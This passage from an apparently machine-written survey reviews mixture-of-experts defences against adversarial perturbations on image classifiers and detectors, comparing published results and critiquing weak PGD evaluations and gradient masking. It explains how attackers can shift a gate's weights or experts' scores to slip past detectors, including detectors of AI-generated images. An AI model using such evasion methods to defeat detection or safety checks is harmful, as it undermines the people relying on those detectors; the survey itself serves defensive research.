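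They also proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem, where the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are mostly noise but correlate slightly with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has an average of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

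An ℓ∞ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can move the sum by 400, turning a typical +200 into −200, but can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can change the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails under the ℓ1 attack, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this problem can have an error rate below 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

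The trade-off is less extreme on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network on whichever attack did more damage to each image, it classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks. Without any trade-off, that figure could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the accuracies that networks trained against each attack alone achieved on their own attacks, so the trade-off lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

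Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, choose between the attacks at every step instead of at the end. Their method, multi-steepest descent (MSD), tries ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps each time and keeps the one that increases the loss most. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against all three kinds of attack together from 40.6% to 47.0%.

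Training on several attacks can also produce a network that only appears robust. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold. The gradient for those pixels is zero, so gradient attacks can't use them, even though a larger change to one could still fool the network. This effect, called gradient masking, made the network seem to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

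### What a gate could recover

A gate that recognised the kind of attack could in principle recover the lost five points by choosing the right specialist. Tramèr and Boneh describe a case where a simple rule would be enough. One of their attacks rotates and shifts the image, which leaves black areas at the edges, so a rule could send images with black edges to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. This would give the highest average accuracy over the two attacks that those networks could achieve.

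This rule is a hard gate written by hand, and an attacker who knows the rule can exploit it. The attacker can rotate an image slightly, so that it goes to the rotation network, and then add ℓ∞ noise. That network had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks of this kind on a single network trained against both attacks, giving each part only a share of its usual budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one attack to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. They also warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither.

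### Mixture of Robust Experts

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system with a trained gate. One expert was trained on unaltered images and four on adversarial images, two with ℓ2 limits and two with ℓ∞ limits. A larger version added experts for simulated fog and snow. The gate is another ResNet-18, which gives every expert a softmax weight.

After training the experts separately, Xu, Wang and colleagues froze all but the experts' last layers. They then trained those layers and the gate together on attacks against the whole mixture, alternating between the kinds of attack. Adding an expert for a new kind of attack therefore doesn't require retraining the others in full. The table compares the mixture's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with that of single networks. The attack budgets are 1.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

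| System | No attack | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ2 only | 80.7 | 48.0 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 53.4 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ only | 81.3 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| Trained with MSD | 76.2 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| MoRE | 81.8 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 50.6 |

MoRE beats the MSD network in four of the five columns, and its clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher. Compared with the network trained only against ℓ2 attacks, MoRE is one to three points better without an attack and under PGD, but three to four points worse under DeepFool. A single network of the kind MoRE uses as an expert therefore does about as well as the whole mixture.

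The weather results suggest that the gate often failed to favour the right expert, even though nobody had designed the fog or snow to mislead it. A network trained on fog classified 88.4% of foggy images correctly, compared with 65.2% for the larger version of MoRE. On snow, the figures were 82.7% and 62.0%. MoRE still did better than single networks trained on all the attacks and weather effects together, the best of which reached 60.8% on fog and 53.0% on snow.

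Hou and Liu later retested MoRE against PGD with budgets from 0 to 8/255. MoRE's average accuracy was 67.75%, compared with 69.79% for a single ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, although MoRE had five times as many parameters. The ResNet-18 was more accurate at every budget except zero. A plain ensemble kept 94.5% clean accuracy but had only 20.1% at 8/255, compared with 41.2% for MoRE. The gate and joint training therefore improved on averaging under strong attacks.

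This retest varied only the size of an ℓ∞ attack, but MoRE's developers had designed MoRE for different kinds of attack. Hou and Liu were also promoting a rival design, a single network that receives the attack budget as an extra input. Their network averaged 74.66% when they supplied the true budget, which a real defender wouldn't know, and 73.14% when they always set it to 8/255. The second figure is the fairer comparison, and it is still more than five points above MoRE's, even though their network has about a fifth of the parameters.

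### Training the gate and experts in turn

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) studies a mixture inside a single network. In each layer, a hard gate picks one of two experts, each using half of the layer's channels. The experts don't specialise in different attacks, but the paper is relevant because it shows that adversarial training can go wrong when a gate is involved.

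Adversarially training the whole mixture at once gave lower robust accuracy than training an ordinary network the size of one path through it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues traced this to poor coordination between the gates and the experts. When they made the gates robust first and then the experts, the gates lost some of their robustness because the experts they had adapted to had changed.

The AdvMoE method alternates between attacking the mixture on one batch of images to update only the gates, and attacking it again on another batch to update only the experts. Each part therefore repeatedly adapts to the latest version of the other. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD or AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

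| System | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 50.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Mixture, trained all at once | 45.6 | 40.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.8 | 45.1 | 55.7 | 45.9 |

Alternating training clearly helped the mixture, by almost five points under AutoAttack. The mixture's advantage over the full network is much less certain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report gains of 1 to 4 points, but they measured those with PGD. Under AutoAttack, the four-point lead on the Wide ResNet shrinks to 0.8, and the leads on CIFAR-100 are only 0.1 and 0.2 points. PGD probably overestimated the mixture's robustness more than the full network's, which can happen when a hard gate interrupts the gradient.

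AdvMoE's more certain benefit is speed. Because each image uses only one path, the ResNet-18 mixture needs 72% less computation per image than the full network, and the Wide ResNet mixture needs 67% less. Training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

### Experts from a curve between two networks

*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) revisits experts for different kinds of attack. Training a complete network for each kind takes a lot of compute. A specialist can also be very weak against the other kinds, which leaves the mixture vulnerable if an attacker gets the gate to choose the wrong specialist.

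They train only two networks in full, one against ℓ1 attacks and one against ℓ∞ attacks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of these networks, a curve between them is

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

At t = 0 the formula gives the first network, and at t = 1 the second. Every value in between gives another complete network. The bend in the curve depends on ω, which has as many parameters as a network. Zhang and Wang train ω by picking random values of t and making the resulting networks resist the worst of the three kinds of attack. They update only the 30% of ω's parameters that had the largest gradients at the start, which shortens this stage by about 36%.

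Networks near each end of the curve are best against the attack used there, while those in between are better against ℓ2 attacks. Zhang and Wang first measure each network's accuracy against the kind of attack against which it does worst, and discard any network more than two points below the best such accuracy. From the rest, they take the best on unaltered images and the best against each kind of attack, which gives four experts.

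In the finished system, the four experts share all but three layers. Zhang and Wang copy from each expert only the three layers that respond most strongly to attacks. A separate hard gate at each of these layers picks one expert. Zhang and Wang then train the experts' layers and the gates together on clean and attacked images.

They compared the system with a single network trained with MSD, and with ERMC, an earlier method that picks one network from a similar curve. The table gives accuracy (%) under AutoAttack. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all three kinds of attack.

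| Images | System | No attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.7 | 17.4 | 35.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.9 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.2 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

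Robust CurveMoE scores highest in every column, with a gain of just over two points against all three attacks together. Using five expert layers instead of three raised that result to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100. Seven layers gave no further gain and, on CIFAR-100, took more than twice as long to train as three. Zhang and Wang argue that averaging the experts would dilute the strongest one, but they give no results for an average, so the benefit of the gates is unmeasured.

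They also tried an attack designed for their system. It makes ℓ∞ changes that push the gates towards the ℓ1 expert and make that expert give a wrong label. The results support their strict selection of experts. On ImageNet-100, allowing experts up to ten points below the best raised accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks from 42.0% to 47.5%, but lowered accuracy under this attack from 38.2% to 15.7%.

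The same attack casts doubt on the comparison with single networks. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 14.6% even with the strict selection, below the 18.2% that the table gives for all three attacks together. If 14.6% is the accuracy of the complete system and the ℓ∞ budget was the same, the true figure for all three can't be higher than that. This is below the results for both MSD and ERMC, which have no gate to attack. On ImageNet-100, the same reasoning gives at most 38.2%, still slightly above ERMC's 37.5%.

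### Treating attacked images as classes of their own

Adversarial training may be the wrong starting point for detectors of AI-generated images. An attacker can fool these detectors by adding a faint perturbation to a generated picture so that it passes as real. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that adversarial training badly damaged such detectors and sometimes made them fail altogether. They attribute this to the training mixing up internal features that the detector needs to keep apart.

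In a detector with ordinary training, by contrast, they found that the perturbation moves an attacked image's features far from those of unaltered images, which makes attacked images easy to separate. Their defence therefore leaves the trained feature extractor unchanged and learns new class boundaries from its features, treating attacked images as separate classes. Some experts learn the feature patterns of particular attacks, while shared experts learn what different attacks have in common, which should help against new attacks.

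Zhang, Diao and colleagues report that, under several typical attacks, average accuracy was 18.92% higher than with existing defences on images from ProGAN, an older image generator, and 12.56% higher on images from Stable Diffusion. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. An attacker who knows the defence could also try to keep the image's features close to those of real pictures. The extractor has not been trained to resist this, and He and colleagues used much the same method to defeat earlier detectors that relied on a classifier's internal features.

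### Divided We Fall

The largest reported gain from a soft gate over adversarially trained classifiers comes from *Divided We Fall*, by Meymani and Razavi-Far. Their mixture contains nine ResNet-18 networks, one trained on unaltered images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. The FGSM budget varies at random from 0.01 to 0.09, and the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50, so that the networks don't fit one attack too closely. The PGD budget is always 8/255, or about 0.031.

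The nine experts are less varied than they might seem. FGSM and PGD both use an ℓ∞ limit, so no expert trains against another kind of perturbation. The four experts in each group are trained the same way and differ only by chance, for example in their starting parameters.

The gate is a small four-layer network that takes the image itself as input and gives each expert a softmax weight. Meymani and Razavi-Far train the nine experts separately for 150 passes through the data, then train them together with the gate for another 100. Each batch includes three versions of each image: the original, one altered with FGSM and one altered with PGD. They rely on the soft gate and the separate early training, rather than a balance penalty, to prevent gate collapse.

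The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10, in accuracy (%). SoE is an earlier mixture with a hard gate. The last column uses 100 PGD steps from each of three starting points.

| System | No attack | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 92.4 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| DenseNet-169, undefended | 95.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18, trained on FGSM | 89.2 | 48.4 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
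| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 88.0 | 41.5 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| AdvMoE | 88.3 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| SoE | 81.7 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Divided We Fall | 91.2 | 74.8 | 65.5 | 64.2 |

On these figures, the mixture is about six points more robust than the PGD-trained network and three points more accurate on unaltered images. Results on SVHN were similar, with 92.4% clean accuracy and 63.7% under the 100-step attack. Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy by much more than this, so the result would be impressive if the attack were strong.

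### Signs that the attack was too weak

The problem is clearest in the undefended networks. A working PGD attack at 8/255 should reduce their accuracy to nearly zero, but all eight that Meymani and Razavi-Far tested in *Divided We Fall* kept between 37% and 48%. In Hou and Liu's test, 20 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0.0%, and Xu, Wang and colleagues got the same result. Hou and Liu's network kept 57.9% at 1/255 and 8.9% at 2/255. The attack in *Divided We Fall* did about as much damage to an undefended ResNet-18 as Hou and Liu's did with a quarter of the budget or less.

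The mixture can't be causing this, because the undefended networks have no gate and no defence that might hide gradients. The cause is more likely how the attack was set up or programmed. Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 50 also lowered the undefended ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.8 points.

A comparison with FGSM also suggests that the PGD attack was too weak. PGD should do more damage than FGSM, but 100 steps of PGD left the PGD-trained network with 58.1% accuracy, while FGSM reduced it to 41.5% with a slightly smaller budget. FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the FGSM-trained network, AdvMoE and SoE. PGD did do more damage to *Divided We Fall*, but that doesn't make its 64.2% reliable, because the same PGD attack had failed on much easier targets.

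The PGD-trained network is also an uncertain baseline. It scored 58.1% under PGD, higher than the 43% to 50% measured for similar networks by Hou and Liu; Xu, Wang and colleagues; and Zhang, Cai and colleagues. Under FGSM it scored 41.5%, about 11 points below the 52.4% in Hou and Liu's test. The mixture's lead could therefore be larger or smaller than six points under a sound attack, or it could disappear.

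Meymani and Razavi-Far give three reasons why gradient masking should not explain their result. They computed the attack's gradients through every expert, the gate and the final loss. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the FGSM budget and the number of PGD steps. The finished mixture also uses no randomness, so it always gives the same output and gradients for the same image.

These points rule out some errors, such as attacking the experts while ignoring the gate. But correctly computed gradients can still be useless, as in the MNIST networks that ignored small pixel values. A steady fall in accuracy under stronger attacks is weak evidence against gradient masking when the fall is small, and going from 10 PGD steps to 100 with restarts lowered the mixture's accuracy by only 1.3 points. The lack of randomness rules out masking caused by randomness, but not masking from other causes.

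Their "adaptive" attack adds little to the evidence. It is designed to average gradients over several random runs of a model, but the mixture isn't random, so they used one run, which makes the attack ordinary 100-step PGD. They left transferred and black-box attacks for future work, arguing that an attacker with full knowledge is the hardest test. That is true only if the attacker uses the knowledge well, and when gradients are a poor guide to what will fool the model, an attack that doesn't use them can do more damage.

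Even if the 64% stayed the same under a stronger attack, the experiments wouldn't show that the gate was responsible. Meymani and Razavi-Far didn't test a plain average of the same nine experts, a hard gate, or a mixture without the separate early training. They also didn't train a single network on their mix of unaltered images and FGSM and PGD images of varying strength. The PGD network in the table was trained on only one fixed attack, so some or all of the mixture's lead could come from its more varied training. They say a full set of comparisons would have taken too much computation.

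Running all nine experts also takes roughly nine times as much computation per image as running one ResNet-18. Training took about five days on two Nvidia H100 processors, or 240 processor-hours.

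## Which fails first, the gate or the experts?

An attacker can get past a gated mixture by changing the gate weights or the experts' outputs. In the earlier example, detectors A, B and C gave an image log-odds scores of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The gate's raw numbers were 1.0, 0 and 0.5, and the combined attack probability was 73%. Suppose a perturbation changes the gate's raw numbers to −1, 1 and 0.5 but not the three scores.

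| Detector | Score | Weight before | Weight after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.19 | 0.57 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The combined score drops from 0.98 to −0.24, which lowers the attack probability from 73% to 44%. Detector A still gives the image an 88% probability of being an attack, but its score now has little weight in the combined score.

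If the gate's output doesn't change, the attacker has to lower the experts' scores. A is the natural target because it has the largest weight. The attacker can bring the combined probability down to 44% by lowering A's score alone from 2.0 to about −0.4. Doing the same through B alone would require lowering its score from −1.0 to about −7.6.

An attacker who changes only the weights can't push the combined score below the lowest individual score, here −1.0, or 27%. If all three detectors had scored the image at 2.0 or higher, no change of weights could have hidden it. An attack on the gate alone therefore works only if at least one detector has already missed the attack. The gate and the detectors usually receive the same image, so one perturbation can change both the weights and the scores.

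### Why disagreement between experts matters

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change with its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. A small constant makes a classifier harder to attack, because a small perturbation can't move its output far.

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, proved an upper limit on this constant for a mixture with a soft gate. The limit is the largest constant of any single expert plus a term for the gate. With two experts, the gate's term at a given input is

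w₁ w₂ · |s₁ − s₂| · ‖∇ₓg₁ − ∇ₓg₂‖

Here s₁ and s₂ are the experts' outputs, and the last factor is how fast a perturbation can change the difference between the gate's logits. The product w₁w₂ peaks at 0.25 when the experts have equal weight and is close to zero when one expert has nearly all the weight. A perturbation can therefore do the most damage through the gate on inputs where two experts have similar weights but very different outputs.

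If two detectors each have a weight of 0.5 and score an image at 2.0 and −1.0, multiplying the two weights by the difference between the scores gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 3.0 = 0.75. If they score it at 2.0 and 1.8, the result is 0.05, so the same small change in the gate shifts the combined score only a fifteenth as much.

Puigcerver and colleagues also showed how specialisation can make the experts less sensitive than a single network. Suppose the inputs fall into four groups, each with its own set of features, and all other features are zero. A single linear model needs weights for all four sets, so it reacts to a change in any of them. An expert that handles one group needs weights only for that group's features. If each expert has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the single model's constant is √4 = 2. With E experts, the single model's constant is √E times each expert's.

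This result requires linear experts, cleanly separated data and a fixed assignment of inputs to experts. The last condition removes the gate's term, because the attacker can't change the assignment. The advantage can also disappear when the groups overlap. In one example, two experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same correct answers, and the single model has a constant of 0, lower than either expert's. But that model outputs zero for every input, so its stability is of no use.

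Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, reached a similar conclusion about random noise. In their linear model, a mixture can filter out noise in features that the chosen expert doesn't use, provided the gate chooses correctly. If a perturbation sends the input to the wrong expert, a single network can do better. When they tested two image classifiers under heavy noise, the mixture scored 59.7% and the single network 46.6%. However, the mixture received images 384 pixels wide and the single network 224, so the gap may not come entirely from the experts.

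### Early tests on ImageNet

Puigcerver and colleagues also ran some of the first attacks on large image mixtures. They compared a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with a version that had 32 experts in every second feedforward layer. A hard gate picked two experts for each patch. On unaltered ImageNet images, the mixture had an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary transformer. The mixture also had the lower error rate under 40-step PGD attacks over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

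The paper describes the two models as using the same amount of computation, but by its own figures the mixture uses about 39% more. A larger ordinary transformer roughly matched the mixture's accuracy, using about 44% more computation than the mixture.

The attacks often changed the gate's choices. In the first expert layer, the share of choices changed reached almost 20% with ordinary PGD and about 50% with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version used in AutoAttack. The mixture still did better than the ordinary transformer. Puigcerver and colleagues inferred that experts on either side of a boundary in the gate give similar outputs, so it matters little which one the gate picks. This fits their formula, in which the gate's term is zero when the experts agree.

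The changes in the gate were mostly a side effect of attacks on the label. Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked the gate's balance penalties and found that this gave the attacker no significant advantage. But upsetting the balance differs from steering an image to the expert most likely to misclassify it.

### Separate attacks on the gate and the experts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, measured the two weaknesses separately. Their mixture had four experts, each a complete classifier, and a single-layer hard gate that picked one. To attack the gate, they searched for a perturbation that changed its choice while the experts still received the original image. To attack the experts, they held the gate weights fixed. In both cases, they then ran the whole mixture on the perturbed image.

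The table gives the accuracy (%) of a mixture with no adversarial training. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Images and attack | No attack | Gate targeted | Experts targeted | Whole mixture targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92.1 | 54.7 | 3.1 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.1 | 55.2 | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 82.1 | 59.0 | 29.2 | 34.5 |
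| Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.1 | 59.0 | 26.1 | 14.2 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that the experts are much more vulnerable than the gate, and attributed this to the experts' greater complexity. On CIFAR-10, attacking the experts alone removed almost all of the mixture's accuracy.

The last column is not a reliable measure of robustness, however. Someone attacking the whole mixture could always submit the images made against the experts, so a sound attack would leave at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD left 52.5%, probably because the hard gate interrupted its gradients. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a weighted average to compute the attack, accuracy fell only to 46.0%. The lowest figure in each row is therefore the best estimate of robustness, and a better attack could lower it further.

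The gate's results are also hard to interpret. Some of the drop from 92.1% to 54.7% may come from experts misclassifying the perturbed image rather than from the gate's routing. On Tiny ImageNet, the PGD attack on the gate raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained mixture from 70.8% to 83.8%, so that result isn't evidence that the gate is robust.

### Strengthening the second choice

Although Zhang, Xu and colleagues blamed the experts, their remedy also addresses the gate. During ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the mixture's clean accuracy suddenly dropped by more than 20 points and its robust accuracy by more than 10. They attributed this to the gate switching to experts that adversarial training had left weak. Their method, robust training with experts' robustification (RT-ER), therefore also trains the expert with the second-largest gate weight:

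loss = CE(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

The cross-entropy, CE, is the usual classification loss, computed for the whole mixture F on the attacked image. KL measures how far the second expert's output on the attacked image moves from its output on the original, and β weights this term. If an attack pushes the gate to its second choice, that expert, trained with this loss, should also resist the perturbation.

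The next table compares the accuracy (%) of RT-ER, AdvMoE and TRADES on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. AdvMoE trains the gate and experts in turn, and TRADES is a common form of adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | Gate targeted | Experts targeted | Whole mixture targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.8 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 38.9 |
| AdvMoE | 76.8 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| RT-ER | 75.9 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 54.4 |

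RT-ER's lowest accuracy under attack is 54.4%, about 10 points above AdvMoE's. With TRADES, attacking the gate or the experts alone leaves accuracy at about 55%, but attacking both lowers it to 38.9%, so the weaknesses add up. RT-ER nearly closes the gap between attacking one part and attacking both. The paper gives more prominence to RT-ER's 69.1% accuracy under PGD, which overestimates its robustness by about 15 points. RT-ER is also sensitive to β. Raising β from 1 to 6 improved accuracy under PGD from 64.1% to 69.1%, but at 9 the mixture learned nothing and scored 10%, the same as guessing.

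*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its test replaces the experts that the gate ranks highest for each token (a word or part of a word) with middle-ranked ones, to imitate a plausible mistake by the gate. The training method most improved the experts that receive a middling share of the tokens.

### Pairing a standard mixture with a robust one

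To recover the clean accuracy that robust training costs, Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined a standard mixture F_S with a robust one F_R:

F = (1 − α) F_S + α F_R

The weight α is the same for every image, so an attacker can't change it. With α at 0.7, the standard mixture can add at most 0.3 to a wrong class. The combined prediction is therefore correct whenever the robust mixture gives the correct class at least 0.43 more probability than any other, because 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3.

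On CIFAR-10, joining two already trained mixtures, one standard and one robust, gave 89.8% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 33.6% when aimed at the pair and to 14.3% when aimed only at the standard mixture. Evidently, the robust mixture's predictions were often not confident enough to override the standard one's. Joint training raised clean accuracy to 92.3% and accuracy under the two attacks to 54.6% and 45.6%, respectively.

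Zhang, Xu and colleagues measure a single mixture's robustness by its lowest figure. By the same measure, the jointly trained pair scores 45.6%, about nine points lower than RT-ER alone, but its clean accuracy is 16 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, joint training raised the lowest figure only from 26.9% to 28.8%.

### A stronger attack reverses the order

*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* also used a hard gate over four complete networks, to recognise human actions in video clips, but reached the opposite result once the attacks were designed for mixtures. The table gives the accuracy (%) of an adversarially trained mixture at an attack budget of 8/255. Without an attack, the mixture scored about 50%.

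| Target | PGD | Attack designed for mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 42.2 | 18.1 |
| Experts | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| Both | 22.1 | 5.0 |

Under PGD, the gate looks sturdier than the experts, as it did to Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Under the stronger attacks, the gate does worse, so a gate that seems robust may just not have been attacked well. The experts here also had adversarial training, unlike the CIFAR-10 experts that fell to 3%. When the experts are harder to fool, an attacker has more to gain from attacking the gate.

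The paper's own defence trains the gate, the weak experts and the whole mixture in turn. It raised accuracy under the joint attack from 6.2% to 34.0%, and under AutoAttack from 21.4% to 34.3%. The joint-attack comparison favours the defence because its training used closely related attacks.

Strengthening only the gate is not enough. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues did this before developing AdvMoE, the gate's routing stayed the same in 76% of attacks, but more than half of those attacks still fooled the classifier.

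Other tests of gate stability are less demanding. In *FaceMoE* (2026), a face-recognition system, each of three experts kept receiving about a third of the inputs under FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack. But these shares can stay the same even if the gate sends many individual inputs to different experts, because the changes can cancel out. The choice of expert matters in this system, since deliberately switching experts lowered the rate of correct first matches from 76.2% to 69.7%.

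*L2R* (2026) added random noise to the gate's input and measured how often the gate's first choice of expert stayed the same. In one compact design, limiting how strongly the gate's scoring function could respond raised that share from 67% to 98%, but an ordinary linear gate already reached 97%. *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2025) trained a gate to make consistent choices on perturbed images, which raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Neither result shows how well the gate would resist a deliberate attack.

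### Traffic scenes: mixtures against ensembles

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) compared gated mixtures with fixed ensembles of the same experts. The models labelled every pixel in photographs of traffic. One expert had trained on city streets and the other on highways. The gate used features from both experts and, in the versions shown below, set a separate weight for each class of object. Some mixtures had an extra convolutional layer after the weighted sum.

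The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU, %), which is the area where the predicted and true regions for each class overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and averaged over the classes. The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. A universal attack uses one perturbation for all images. DeepLabv3+ and FRRN are network designs.

| Design and system | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Universal PGD |
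|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, ensemble (maximum) | 40.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, mixture | 44.4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepLabv3+, mixture with extra layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| FRRN, single network | 50.3 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| FRRN, ensemble (maximum) | 45.6 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| FRRN, mixture | 50.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
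| FRRN, mixture with extra layer | 50.9 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Mixtures showed a clear gain over ensembles only for DeepLabv3+ under FGSM, although Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner concluded that mixtures are more robust in most cases. Most of that gain came with the extra layer, which the ensembles didn't have. Under universal attacks, the mixtures in the table did worse than the ensembles. A simpler gate, with one weight per expert, did better than the DeepLabv3+ ensembles at 3.3%, but slightly worse than the single network.

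Ten steps of PGD left every system below 3% accuracy. None of the experts had adversarial training, so there was little robustness for the gate to preserve. The study included no separate attack on the gate, so its results can't show which part failed first.

### What gate collapse does to robustness

Gate collapse can leave a mixture with a few well-trained experts and several weak ones. As a result, some single experts resisted PGD better than the complete mixture in Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100. This happened in three of the five networks trained with the switch loss, those with 4, 16 and 32 experts.

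Besides the favoured experts' extra adversarial training, another possible reason is that fixing the expert removes the gate, so the attacker can no longer gain by changing the gate's choice. The paper doesn't specify whether PGD was run afresh against each fixed expert. If images made against the whole mixture were reused, the fixed experts faced a transferred attack, which is easier to withstand.

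Collapse is still undesirable, because spreading the work among experts with an entropy penalty usually made the whole mixture more robust. Robust accuracy rose as the number of experts increased to eight, then fell as more were added, possibly because each expert received too few training examples. Without adversarial training, the expert layers added little robustness with either penalty.

Collapse also makes attacks on the gate more dangerous. On ordinary images, a collapsed mixture behaves much like a single network, and its neglected experts do no harm. An attacker who can change the gate's choice can route images to those experts.

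### What this means for a gate over detectors

The experiments above used classifiers, or layers inside classifiers, rather than detectors. Redundancy seems to have protected some of those systems, because an attacker gains nothing by making the gate switch between two classifiers that would give an image the same label.

A gate over detectors can't rely on this, because a gate is useful only when the detectors disagree. In ENAD's worst case, a gate could have improved the combination by favouring the Mahalanobis detector over LID, but an attacker who shifted the weight back to LID would undo the benefit. The more the detectors specialise, the more the gate can help and the more an attacker can gain by manipulating it.

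Some designs, such as the graph defence in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, depend on the gate even more. If an attacker disguises an altered part of the graph so that the gate classifies it as ordinary, the robust experts may never run.

*Divided We Fall* argues that a soft gate avoids the abrupt switches of a hard one. The three-detector example supports this for small changes. If an attack moves A's raw number from 1.0 to 0.74 and C's from 0.5 to 0.76, a hard gate switches from A to C, and the attack probability drops from 88% to 62%. With a soft gate, it drops only from 73% to 69%. But the larger shift at the start of this section lowered the soft gate's probability from 73% to 44%, so a soft gate doesn't protect against an attacker who can shift it far enough.

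A designer could also limit the gate's influence. If the gate controls only half of the total weight and the three detectors share the other half equally, the same large shift lowers the attack probability from 68% to 53%, which still raises the alarm at a threshold of 50%. The drawback is that when the gate is right, the attack probability is 68% instead of 73%. Neither precaution helps if the perturbation lowers all the detectors' scores, as He and colleagues managed with three detectors in 2017.

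## Does the approach work for prompts to language models and for machine-written text?

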